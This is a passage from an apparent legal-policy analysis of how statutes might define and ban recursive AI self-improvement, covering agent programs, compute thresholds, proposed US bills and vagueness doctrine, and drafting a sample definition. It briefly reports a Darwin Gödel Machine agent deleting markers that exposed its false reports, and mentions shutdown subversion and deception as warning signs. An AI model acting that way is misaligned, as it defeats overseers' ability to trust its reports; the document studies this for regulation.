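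The red line also concerns what a system can do. AutoGPT can overwrite its own source files if a user lifts its file restriction and turns off confirmation, so even a user who does neither has a program that can cross the line. The signatories wanted developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross it, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* later specified that developers should demonstrate this to domestic authorities. This suits a licensing system, in which the applicant supplies the evidence. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove its case, so a developer should not have to prove that a program lacks an ability.

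The Beijing statement set out principles, and its signatories called for methods to put the red lines into practice. A legislator could adopt the sentence about new systems almost unchanged, but would need to define "approval", "assistance" and "able to".

### *A Narrow Path* and "found systems"

Later in 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan whose first phase aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. One of its conditions for safety is "No AIs improving other AIs". The phrase avoids the problem with "itself" and does not mention human approval, so a company could not satisfy it by having an engineer sign off on the changes.

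Read literally, the condition would stop an engineer from using any AI to tune a photograph classifier. *A Narrow Path* limits it with a new term, "found systems". According to its reply to a critic in the discussion of the plan, the measure applies only to AI systems found through mathematical optimization, not to AI or other code that people wrote.

A neural network is a found system, because a training process discovers its weights. Programmers wrote Chromium's updater, the compiler and the script that tries 64 combinations of settings, so these are not found systems. Neither is TPE, a human-written program that chooses training settings by a fixed statistical method, even though its choices improve as results come in. An investigator could usually establish whether a program was written by people or found by training, so "found system" is easier to apply than "autonomous".

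The restriction is harder to apply to a mixture of human-written and found software. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with Python code that people wrote. Claude, a system found by mathematical optimization, then rewrote much of it, and a search kept the versions that worked. If the restriction depends on who makes the improvement, it covers the machine because of Claude's role. If it depends on what is being improved, a defendant could argue that mathematical optimization did not find the readable Python code. However, the search used scores to choose which versions to modify, which is a kind of optimization.

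The exemption does little for the large laboratories. Most of them already use AI tools to write code for new models, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. A strict reading would cover an assistant that completes a line of training code, even if an engineer reads every suggestion. The critic thought the condition would be "too unpopular to implement" or, if relaxed, too weak to be useful. He also doubted that it addressed many dangers the plan's other conditions did not. His first objection is more persuasive for a legislator, since a ban on all AI assistance would immediately disrupt ordinary engineering.

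### Approval in the agent programs

Human approval is a weaker requirement than human review because a person can approve a change without examining it. A ban on improvement "without human approval" could require a person to approve the start of the process, each change, or the finished version before anyone uses it. The agent programs differ in which of these a person approves.

| Program | Who agrees to the start? | Who agrees to each change? | Who agrees to a new version before it runs? |
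|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with confirmation | The user | The user | The user |
| AutoGPT in continuous mode | The user | Nobody | Nobody |
| Original BabyAGI | The user | Nobody | It has no new versions |
| Newer BabyAGI | The user | Nobody | Nobody |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers | Nobody | Nobody, but automatic tests reject some |

If starting the program counts as human approval, the ban affects none of the programs in the table. If the law requires approval of each change, whether AutoGPT complies depends on a setting its user controls. The original BabyAGI violates the ban only if the law treats its stored results as changes to the program, and it would be strange for the ban to cover a program that manages a to-do list.

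Even with AutoGPT's confirmation step, a user can approve a self-modification without knowing it. The model might propose to run a Python script that overwrites part of AutoGPT, and the user might authorize the command without opening the file. A statute should therefore require approval of the change itself, based on information that shows what the change does.

A ban should also specify who must approve. An AutoGPT user may be unable to read Python, and an employee who writes the next version of a model may be the least inclined to reject it. Khanna's bill would give the final decision to a federal agency, which has no stake in the result but could never review individual edits as fast as an agent makes them.

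### How many changes a person can review

Suppose a laboratory's agents make 1,000 changes a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. Reviewing them all takes about 33 hours, so the laboratory needs five reviewers who do nothing else for eight hours a day. If one reviewer approves all 1,000 in an eight-hour day, she spends about 29 seconds on each. Every change in the log then has a human approval, but she has probably read very few of them properly.

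The Darwin Gödel Machine would have been much easier to review. It produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, and only about 41 of them (51.3 percent) could still edit code. An engineer could have reviewed those 41 in roughly ten hours at 15 minutes each, a small expense compared with the run's $22,000 cost.

Real review therefore limits how fast a system can change itself. One reviewer who spends two minutes on each change can review 240 in an eight-hour day. If the system produces more than that, the company has to hire more reviewers or run the system less often. This limit may be the best argument for the approval element, although it gives companies an equally strong reason to make approval nominal.

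The law would have to define what counts as one change. Otherwise a company could combine 1,000 edits into one update and seek a single approval, or split a dangerous edit into ten pieces that each look harmless. For a recursive system, a sensible unit is a version that will make further changes. Reviewers could then skip failed experiments, but they would have to examine each version before it could produce the next. If a version had new weights, they would examine its test results.

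McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, writes that the human in the loop "needs a real job". The Act gives one fairly exact example. When police or other users of a high-risk system identify someone remotely from a face or another physical trait, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. A self-improvement law could similarly require a qualified reviewer with the power to refuse. It could also require a record of what she saw, how long she spent and how often she refused, so that a log of 1,000 approvals in 20 minutes would be evidence against the company.

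### Void for vagueness

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process prevents the government from punishing people under a law too vague for them to follow. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court said that ordinary people must be able to understand what a criminal law prohibits, and that the law must not encourage arbitrary enforcement.

A ban on self-improvement without "meaningful" human approval could leave each inspector to decide what counts as meaningful. One might accept a weekly meeting, while another might want a signature on every edit. The Supreme Court struck down a California loitering law for this kind of fault. Police had stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in two years under the law, which a state court had interpreted to require "credible and reliable" identification. The Supreme Court found that this left each officer to decide whether a person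 had met the standard.

*Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) is more encouraging for drafters. An Illinois village required shops to get a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop that sold pipes and similar goods challenged the ordinance before the village had enforced it, and lost. The Court allows more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can plan ahead and can often ask the authorities what a rule means. It also allows more where penalties are civil, and less where a law might restrict free speech. Khanna's licensing agency would help justify some vagueness, because developers who were unsure about an agent could ask it. Courts would scrutinize his criminal penalties more closely, and developers would probably also argue that publishing source code is speech.

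*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that lengthened sentences for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another" as a violent felony. Judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing the crime and estimate how dangerous that was, ignoring what the defendant had done. The Court held the clause void for vagueness, even though some crimes clearly fell within it. But it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct.

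A ban on AI "capable of" improving itself requires a court to imagine what a program might do in some other setup, such as AutoGPT with its file restriction lifted. The court would not know which setup to imagine or how likely that setup had to be. A law could instead ban running a system that has rewritten its own code and then used the new code to make another change. That law might still be too broad, but a developer could tell whether she had broken it because it depends on whether specific events happened.

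If the reported bill did not define "recursively self-improve", that term would be its weakest part, because researchers disagree about which systems it covers. A company where AI designs and trains each successor without human involvement would be a clear case under nearly every definition, but after *Johnson*, one clear case does not by itself make a vague law constitutional.

### What "knowingly" can cure

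The Court observed in *Hoffman Estates* that requiring knowledge can make a law less vague, especially by giving people fair notice. Khanna's bill would punish people who "knowingly" deploy an unauthorized system. How much that word reduces the bill's vagueness depends on what they must know to be punished.

If the government only has to prove that a person knew the system had no license, the requirement is easy to understand, but it may still be unclear to her whether the system needed one. If the government must also prove that she knew the system was self-improving, and the law defines that term by facts, the requirement protects anyone unaware of those facts. For example, someone who runs AutoGPT to sort a spreadsheet would not be guilty if the agent unexpectedly overwrote its own source code. Zhang and colleagues could not use this defense, because they built their system to edit itself.

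A knowledge requirement protects researchers much less if the statute doesn't define "recursive self-improvement." A researcher may know every fact about her agent and still not know whether a jury will decide that the term applies to it. The word "knowingly" doesn't define the term or stop a prosecutor from choosing whichever reading suits the case. The requirement therefore works together with a definition based on facts and is a poor substitute for one.

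The superintelligence ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 uses a lower standard. People who "recklessly" breach certain provisions face up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). In criminal law, a reckless person is usually aware of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. An AutoGPT user could be reckless about self-modification, without knowing that it would happen, if she turned on continuous mode after reading a warning that the agent might take actions she would not authorize. This standard makes deliberate ignorance less useful as a defense, but it also exposes more people to prosecution under a vague definition.

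Khanna's penalties for disabling safeguards and logging apply to employees, which leaves a separate gap when a system makes the change itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent deleted the markers that exposed its false reports, and no researcher told it to. A prosecutor would have nobody to charge unless someone learned of the deletion and kept using the agent. Requiring anyone who discovers such a change to stop the system would close most of this gap, and prosecutors could use the developer's own logs to prove that the person knew.

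### The dispute over broad wording

The main argument for broad wording is that a narrow ban would arrive too late. Khanna told NBC in September that recursive self-improvement was "something we don't have the capability to do right now" and that nobody should reach that point. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a ban on recursive self-improvement in October. He warned that a slow response might come "too late," Common Dreams reported. A definition that described today's methods exactly would probably miss the next ones, and companies would design around it.

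Khanna also has a political reason for plain wording. He accuses technology executives of using "jargon to confuse" lawmakers, and he based his bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research. Plain wording would make the bill easier for voters to understand, but his plain description, AI that can train itself, already fits SEAL, a 2025 research method that others have run on a small model. If he believes the ban would cover nothing that exists, he needs a threshold or a definition that excludes such research.

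Only some objections to a ban concern its wording. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he thinks companies can build AI safely. He wants a speed limit so that humans stay "in the loop", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Speaker Johnson doubts that Congress knows enough to write any rules. His objection would apply even to a good definition, though the confusion over "and" and "or" gives it some support.

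Khanna shares part of the worry about China. He told a hearing in December that losing the AI race would be "an economic and national security nightmare", and he wants the pause on recursive self-improvement to be global and verifiable. A definition for a treaty is harder to write, because American and Chinese inspectors would have to reach the same answer about the same program without a common court to settle disputes. They could more easily count training runs and check which model wrote which code than agree on whether a laboratory's approvals were genuine.

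The law professor Peter Salib questions whether the danger is as likely as legislators assume. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), he argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, just as people do. He concludes that regulators should put more effort into other risks. His argument concerns systems that decide for themselves whether to improve, so it is much less reassuring about companies that order their models to build better ones. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, edited their code because people had set them that task. If Salib is right, a ban limited to improvement without human approval would target the rarer case, and a company could avoid the ban in the more common case by signing an approval.

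## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and definitions by compute or capability

To enforce a ban like Khanna's, a prosecutor would have to show how a system improved itself and whether a person had any say in it. Other proposals define the system by the amount of computing used to train it or by what it can do, with little reference to how it gained those abilities. The strictest such proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause work on other advanced systems, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

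The bill's main definitions do not depend on self-improvement, although its sponsors had it in mind. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he says the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

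### Superintelligence defined by ability

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people at cognitive work across most domains or tasks, or could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

This definition does not depend on how a system became so capable. A company would break the law if it reached superintelligence through one enormous training run in which people designed every step, while a company whose models trained a long series of successors would not break this part of the law until one of them met the definition. The definition also excludes every difficult case discussed so far, from the overnight settings search to the Darwin Gödel Machine, because none of them comes close to outperforming people in most domains.

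"Most domains" is hard to apply because the result depends on how the evaluator divides the domains. Suppose a system beats people in mathematics, physics, chemistry, programming, law and medicine, but not in teaching, negotiation, management or design. Counted as ten fields, that is six wins, so the system is superintelligent. If a second evaluator treats mathematics, physics and chemistry as one field, the system wins in four of eight, which is only half and not "most". The result also depends on whether "human" means an average person or the best specialist in each field.

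Nobody can directly test whether a system could destroy humanity, so evidence for the second part of the definition would have to come from narrower tests, such as whether the system can design a pathogen or avoid shutdown. Experts would disagree about what those results imply.

Timing is a problem for both parts. The bill bans developing superintelligence as well as deploying it, but a developer learns what a model can do only during or after training. A developer could therefore commit the offense by training a model that turns out more capable than expected, unless this is one of the bill's provisions that require recklessness.

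### "Can easily be modified"

Sanders and Casar changed their wording during September. They announced the bill on September 3, before releasing its text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The table compares their public descriptions with Stan's account of the introduced text.

| Description | Ability compared with people | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, September 3 | Surpasses human intelligence | Could overthrow human governments, or has abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
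| Earlier summary | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so | Could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity |
| Press release, September 23 | Exceeds people across most domains | Could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Introduced text, in Stan's account | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks | Could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |

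The first row comes from *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, and the second from Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" could decide whether the ban covers a product already on the market. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios reported that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, which roughly means AI that matches people across intellectual work. If Brockman was right, a prosecutor could have argued that Astra was illegal under the earlier wording, but the later wording gives OpenAI a much better defense.

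The phrase "can easily be modified" matters more for self-improvement. Without it, a developer could build a system that falls just short of the definition and leave the final modification to somebody else, or to the system itself. Such modifications can have large effects. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes to agent code alone raised the score on one benchmark by 30 percentage points. A test of the starting agent would have missed most of what the model could do with better agent code.

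But "easily" has no obvious measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search took two weeks and cost about $22,000, which is easy for a large company but difficult for a student. Nobody would have known beforehand that the search would work, and a court would again have to judge a system by what it might become in some other setup. A drafter could replace "easily" with a budget, such as 30 days and $1 million for a competent team working with the model. An evaluator could then test what such a team can achieve, but the result would still be a lower limit, because a better team might do more.

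### The pause and the penalties

The bill defines systems short of superintelligence by training compute. It would pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan. This is a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at the same 10^25 threshold, but it imposes extra duties on the developer instead of requiring a pause.

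The pause would begin at once and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Large departments always have vacancies, so a court that read "fully staffed" literally could keep the pause in place for years. A president who opposed the law might slow hiring, which would extend the pause. Ending the pause on the date the rules take effect would be simpler.

After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

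The prison terms of up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, apply to attempts to circumvent the bans and pauses as well as to violations. A company could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. With penalties this severe, companies would probably avoid some lawful work if they could not tell exactly where the legal limit was, which is a good reason to base the penalties on a numerical threshold.

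### Estimating training compute

The European Commission's rule of thumb for training compute also works for the bill's line. With P weights (engineers usually call them parameters) and D training tokens, it is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training performs per weight for each token. Processing the token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. The training procedure then works backward through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per weight.

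Take a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, roughly the size of the Llama 3 70B model that Meta released in 2024:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

The model's training compute is 63 percent of the threshold of 10^25 operations. With the same number of weights, it would reach the threshold if trained on about 23.8 trillion tokens. Meta's largest model of that year, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and would have been well above the threshold.

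The estimate is good enough to show that a small model is well below the threshold, but it is unreliable for models near it. It leaves out some of the arithmetic that long documents require. In a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, P has to be the number of weights used per token.

Reinforcement learning poses a more serious problem. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer trains it on those attempts according to how well they scored. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model generates 8 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. The training adds 3.4 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to about 9.7 × 10^24, still below the threshold. Generating the attempts takes another 1.1 × 10^24 operations, at two per weight per token. If the law counts these, the total is about 1.08 × 10^25 and the company has broken the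 pause. A criminal statute would have to specify in its text whether they count, as the European Commission tried to do in the annex to its guidelines.

A company could also train the model with 6 × 10^24 operations, stop, and later train it with another 6 × 10^24. The sponsors' penalties for attempts to "circumvent" the pause would presumably apply to a deliberate split, but the government would have to prove that the company meant to avoid the threshold. It would not need to prove this if the statute counted all the training that contributed to the final weights.

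### An agent that rewrites the code around a frozen model

A pause on "development" might stop only the training of new models, or it might also stop fine-tuning and other changes to existing ones. If the law covers modifying an advanced system, a drafter has to decide whether agent code is part of that system.

Suppose the model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine had taken more than 10^25 operations to train. If "system" means the trained model, Zhang and colleagues modified nothing that the bill covers, because the model's weights stayed frozen. They could have continued their work throughout the pause, even if they had switched to the strongest model on sale.

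The other reading treats the model and its agent code as one system. It has some support in ordinary language, since people buy and use the two together, and in the results, since the code edits more than doubled the agent's score. On this reading, every edit modified an advanced AI system, and the researchers could face prison. So could a shop owner who changed the instructions for a customer service chatbot built on the same model. Even the original BabyAGI, with 105 lines of code, would become part of an advanced system whenever its user connected it to a large enough model.

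Neither reading is satisfactory, and a compute threshold cannot help choose between them because an agent and a chatbot can run on the same model. A drafter could count changes to agent code only if they produced a large measured gain in ability, or only if the system made them itself without human review. Neither rule would cover the shop. But the drafter would then need a test of improvement for the first rule or a definition of self-modification for the second, and a compute threshold was attractive partly because it required neither.

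### Precursor characteristics

The bill does contain a short phrase about self-modification. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on AI systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign identified in the sponsors' summary.

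As a warning sign, the phrase works much like the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. If it is too broad, the new department reviews some harmless programs and takes no further action. But using the phrase to define a ban would bring back nearly all the problems of "software that modifies its own code".

In the phrase "modify its own functions", "functions" could mean what a system does or, in a programmer's sense, named pieces of its code. The newer BabyAGI writes and stores functions in the second sense, but it would be odd if that made it a precursor of superintelligence. SEAL fits the first sense because it changes its own weights and therefore what it can do. A model that designs and trains a separate successor fits neither sense, though Casar said he wanted to stop that. His own phrase, "develop new AI instead of humans", describes the target better than "modify its own functions".

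The ban's scope also depends on whether one characteristic is enough. Any good language model can write a convincing lie, so if the capacity to deceive humans were enough, the ban would cover practically every chatbot. Limiting the list to systems above 10^25 operations would exempt small research programs but not commercial chatbots built on large models. Requiring two characteristics, or requiring that a system has displayed them in testing without being instructed to, would narrow the ban considerably.

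### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a less drastic bill a year earlier. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025) would have the Secretary of Energy set up a program to evaluate advanced AI. It sets its compute threshold at more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders bill's threshold. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million per day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

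Hawley's bill also lets the Secretary replace the compute threshold with a different definition of an advanced system if Congress approves it, according to Congress Docket. This is slower than letting an agency change the number on its own, and Congress might never vote on a new definition, but it leaves elected legislators to decide who can be fined $1 million a day.

S. 2938 defines superintelligence as a system that can operate autonomously for long periods, performs at or above human level across most domains, and could modify itself in ways that might circumvent human control. The self-modification requirement probably excludes very few systems that meet the other two. A system that matches or outperforms people in most domains is likely to be a very good programmer. If it can also work alone for weeks, it could surely rewrite its own agent code whenever it had access to the files.

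The exception would be a system that could not access its own code or weights. Suppose a company locks those files but lets the system design and train a more capable successor. The company's lawyers could argue that the system lacks the third feature because it can't modify itself. A drafter could fix this by adding "or create another system" after the words about modifying itself.

The same trait therefore has very different effects in the two bills. Hawley's definition adds it to superhuman ability, which makes it nearly redundant. If the Sanders bill bans systems for showing the trait, a system could become illegal long before it became superintelligent. For example, the agent that deleted the markers exposing its false reports changed its own code and avoided a check on its behavior, but it was a mediocre programmer by the standards of 2026. It falls far outside Hawley's definition of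 superintelligence, but the precursor list, read strictly, would cover it.

### Compute as a legal threshold

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can tell whether they will cross it before they start training. They choose the size of the model and the amount of data, so they can calculate the total compute in advance. They can also check that total against their hardware. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and in practice gets 40 percent of that speed. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips the company has and how long they ran can make the same calculation without seeing the model.

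A compute threshold also exempts small projects without anyone having to determine whether they were recursive or who approved each change, which is a large advantage in a law with prison terms. SEAL's training, Karpathy's autoresearch and the 2016 architecture search all fall far below 10^25 operations.

The disadvantage of a compute threshold is that it measures the amount of computation used in training, not the abilities of the resulting model. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 in three years and fall below the threshold soon afterward. AI systems that improve training methods could shorten that time, so the threshold is likely to lose its effect fastest in the situation it is supposed to prevent.

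Some improvements to training do not affect the compute count. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, for example, shortened Gemini's training but left the arithmetic essentially the same. Such an improvement would bring a company closer to the threshold only if it used the saved time to train a larger model.

Recursive self-improvement below the compute threshold is a more direct gap. A company might already have a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations when the pause begins. During the pause, it could use that model to design a successor and write its training data, then train the successor with 9 × 10^24 operations. The successor would not be an advanced system under the bill, however capable it was, and it could design another of the same size. Each round would comply with the pause unless a separate clause, such as the one on precursor characteristics, covered it. Counting the earlier model's training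 toward the successor would close the gap, but the bill would then also cover anyone who fine-tuned a small model on a chatbot's answers.

The superintelligence ban would apply if the chain eventually produced a model that outperformed people in most domains, which is why the two definitions are combined. It is easy to prove that a system crosses the compute threshold, but the threshold can miss dangerous systems. The ability test covers those systems, though it is hard to prove that a system meets it, and the test may apply too late to stop them.

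### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that tries to deal with the problem of better methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would separately cap post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, at 10^23 operations.

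| System | Training compute | Draft treaty (10^24) | Sanders bill (10^25) | S. 2938 (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine's search | None | Below | Below | Below |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on a billion tokens | 5 × 10^19 | Below | Below | Below |
| 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |

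The cap on post-training is clearer than the word "modifying". For a model with 70 billion weights, 10^23 operations are enough to train on about 240 billion tokens. A hospital that adapted such a model to its own records would almost certainly stay below that. An agent that rewrote only its own code would use no post-training compute, so the cap, like the other thresholds, would not catch it.

The treaty therefore also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. More efficient training is an obvious example, because it would let a country do more under the same cap. This restriction needs the kind of definition that the caps do not need. Karpathy's agent used far too little computing to reach any of the caps, but it was looking for better ways to train language models, and its changes also worked on a larger model. An inspector could reasonably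 call that restricted research, but would then have to explain how it differs from an engineer's overnight search for better settings.

Research on settings is restricted if it produces a method that others can use on larger models, but not if it only produces a better setting for one model. The distinction is sensible, but people often don't know which they have found until somebody tries it on larger models.

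### The bills after the November elections

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the Sanders bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders and Casar said the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they won back the House and Senate in November. Like Khanna, they would have to reintroduce their bill in the new Congress, where Democrats will control the House. They would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams.

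Some groups that share the sponsors' worries want something narrower. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the two lawmakers "deserve credit" but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, the day Hawley introduced it, and Legisletter lists no later action. It too must be reintroduced in the new Congress, so both sets of sponsors can revise their definitions. The easiest improvement to either bill would be to add a sentence covering a system's successors as well as the system.

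## Drafting a definition and testing it

A bill can cover successors with one added sentence, but that sentence broadens the definition, so other elements have to narrow it. The definition below uses four elements to do this. It is an illustration based on the programs and laws already described, and no legislature has considered it.

### Schuett's criteria

Schuett lists six requirements for a legal definition. It should not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive. It should be precise enough for a court to tell clearly whether a case falls under it, and people without expert knowledge should be able to understand it, at least in principle. It should be practicable, so that people can apply every element with little effort, using information they normally have. It should also be flexible enough to survive technical progress.

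Schuett traces the first four requirements to legal principles such as proportionality, legal certainty and the US rule against vague laws. He treats practicability and flexibility only as good legislative practice. A court is therefore more likely to strike down a vague definition than an outdated one. A drafter who can't have both precision and flexibility should usually choose precision, especially in a criminal law.

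Schuett also defines recursive self-improvement as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This definition is easy to understand and names no technique that might go out of use, but it does badly on the other criteria. It covers a chess program that gets better by playing against itself, and leaves out a model that trains a better successor. Schuett's general advice is more useful. He found that a capability alone makes a poor definition and recommended combining several elements, such as a technique and a use.

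Later definitions are mostly about how much AI research is automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, from suggesting ideas to analyzing results. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". These definitions suit measurement and interviews, but a statute that used the first would cover a coding assistant, and one that used the second probably would too.

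Chen and colleagues define a narrower category, open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which a system modifies both itself and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard. If a statute required this, it would exempt a laboratory whose models trained one successor after another against a fixed test that people had written, and any laboratory could keep such a test.

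One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought some mismatch between a red line and the risk of an intelligence explosion was unavoidable: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes." Another doubted that self-improvement had a clear lower limit, since even compiler optimization might count. Drafters have no agreed definition to borrow. The Institute for Security and Technology only announced its $875,000 project on governing self-improving systems in August 2026 (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

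### An illustrative definition

A "covered loop" is a process in which:

- (a) one or more AI systems select and make changes to the weights, training procedure or agent code of an AI system, or create a new AI system;
- (b) the changed or new system then selects or makes further changes of this kind;
- (c) it begins doing so before a qualified person has reviewed the earlier changes; and
- (d) within 12 months, the process either uses more than 10^24 operations of computing, or produces a system that does better on an official test of AI research than every AI system on public sale when the process began.

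Four rules of interpretation go with it:

1. To "select" a change means to decide what change to try.
2. "Agent code" includes prompts, tools and control logic, but not the stored results of finished tasks.
3. "Review" means that a person with the power to reject a change examines it. For new weights, the person examines the new version's test results.
4. If people fixed the code, settings and scoring method of a training run before it began, the whole run counts as one change that people selected.

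The elements avoid the words "self", "recursive" and "autonomously". Google's description of AlphaEvolve shows how little "recursive" can mean. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria write that AlphaEvolve's cycle "repeats recursively", but the cycle evolves the user's code, not the Gemini models that propose the edits.

The definition applies to a process because the improvement may pass through many programs and people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as a whole research system, which may include human researchers. Chen and colleagues point out that one system may improve its outputs, then its evaluator, then its research method. Under element (a), a loop that edits agent code in one round and trains new weights in the next counts as one loop.

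### What each element removes, and how to prove it

Element (a) excludes ordinary software from the definition. A file editor makes only the changes its user tells it to, and people write the source code for each new version of a compiler. The statute would still have to define an AI system. The EU's definition would work, since it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Version histories usually show which person or program wrote a change. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest that companies keep lists of what their AI systems have permission to do, which would help an investigator find loops that nobody had mentioned.

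Element (b) excludes most AutoML, because an image classifier made this way doesn't design the next one. The evidence for this element is a log of which model or agent version the process called in each round. A developer can tie the log to a version by recording a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. The words "selects or makes" prevent a developer from avoiding the definition by leaving the diagnosis to a separate model, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

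Element (b) is looser than the original idea of recursive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky defined as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*. Element (b) requires only that the changed system do further work, not that it do the work better. Proving that it does the work better would take an experiment like the one in which Zhang and colleagues compared the improving agents with a fixed one. The looser requirement will cover some loops that achieve nothing, and element (d) has to exclude them.

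Element (c) excludes AutoGPT when its confirmation step is on, and any laboratory where people examine each version before it builds the next. An approval log is weak evidence of human review, because people can approve work without examining it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a better test. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, and the people responsible for it explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand its design and how the code behaves, but needn't explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. If they fail, they must stop that work and any release that depends on it until they have corrected the failure.

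These audits check only a sample of the approved versions. If reviewers had understood nothing about 5 percent of the versions they approved, an auditor who checked 20 versions at random would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of those (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 60 versions, the chance would be about 95 percent. An audit can therefore reveal a laboratory that has largely stopped reading what it approves, but it can't prove that somebody reviewed every version.

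Element (d) excludes small experiments. A company with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaches the limit of 10^24 operations in about three days. A university with 64 of the same chips would do about 8 × 10^23 in a year of continuous use, just under the limit. The count includes running models as well as training them, because a loop that edits only agent code trains no model. Compute records prove the first half of the element and test results prove the second, which covers loops that achieve a great deal with little computing.

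### The verdicts

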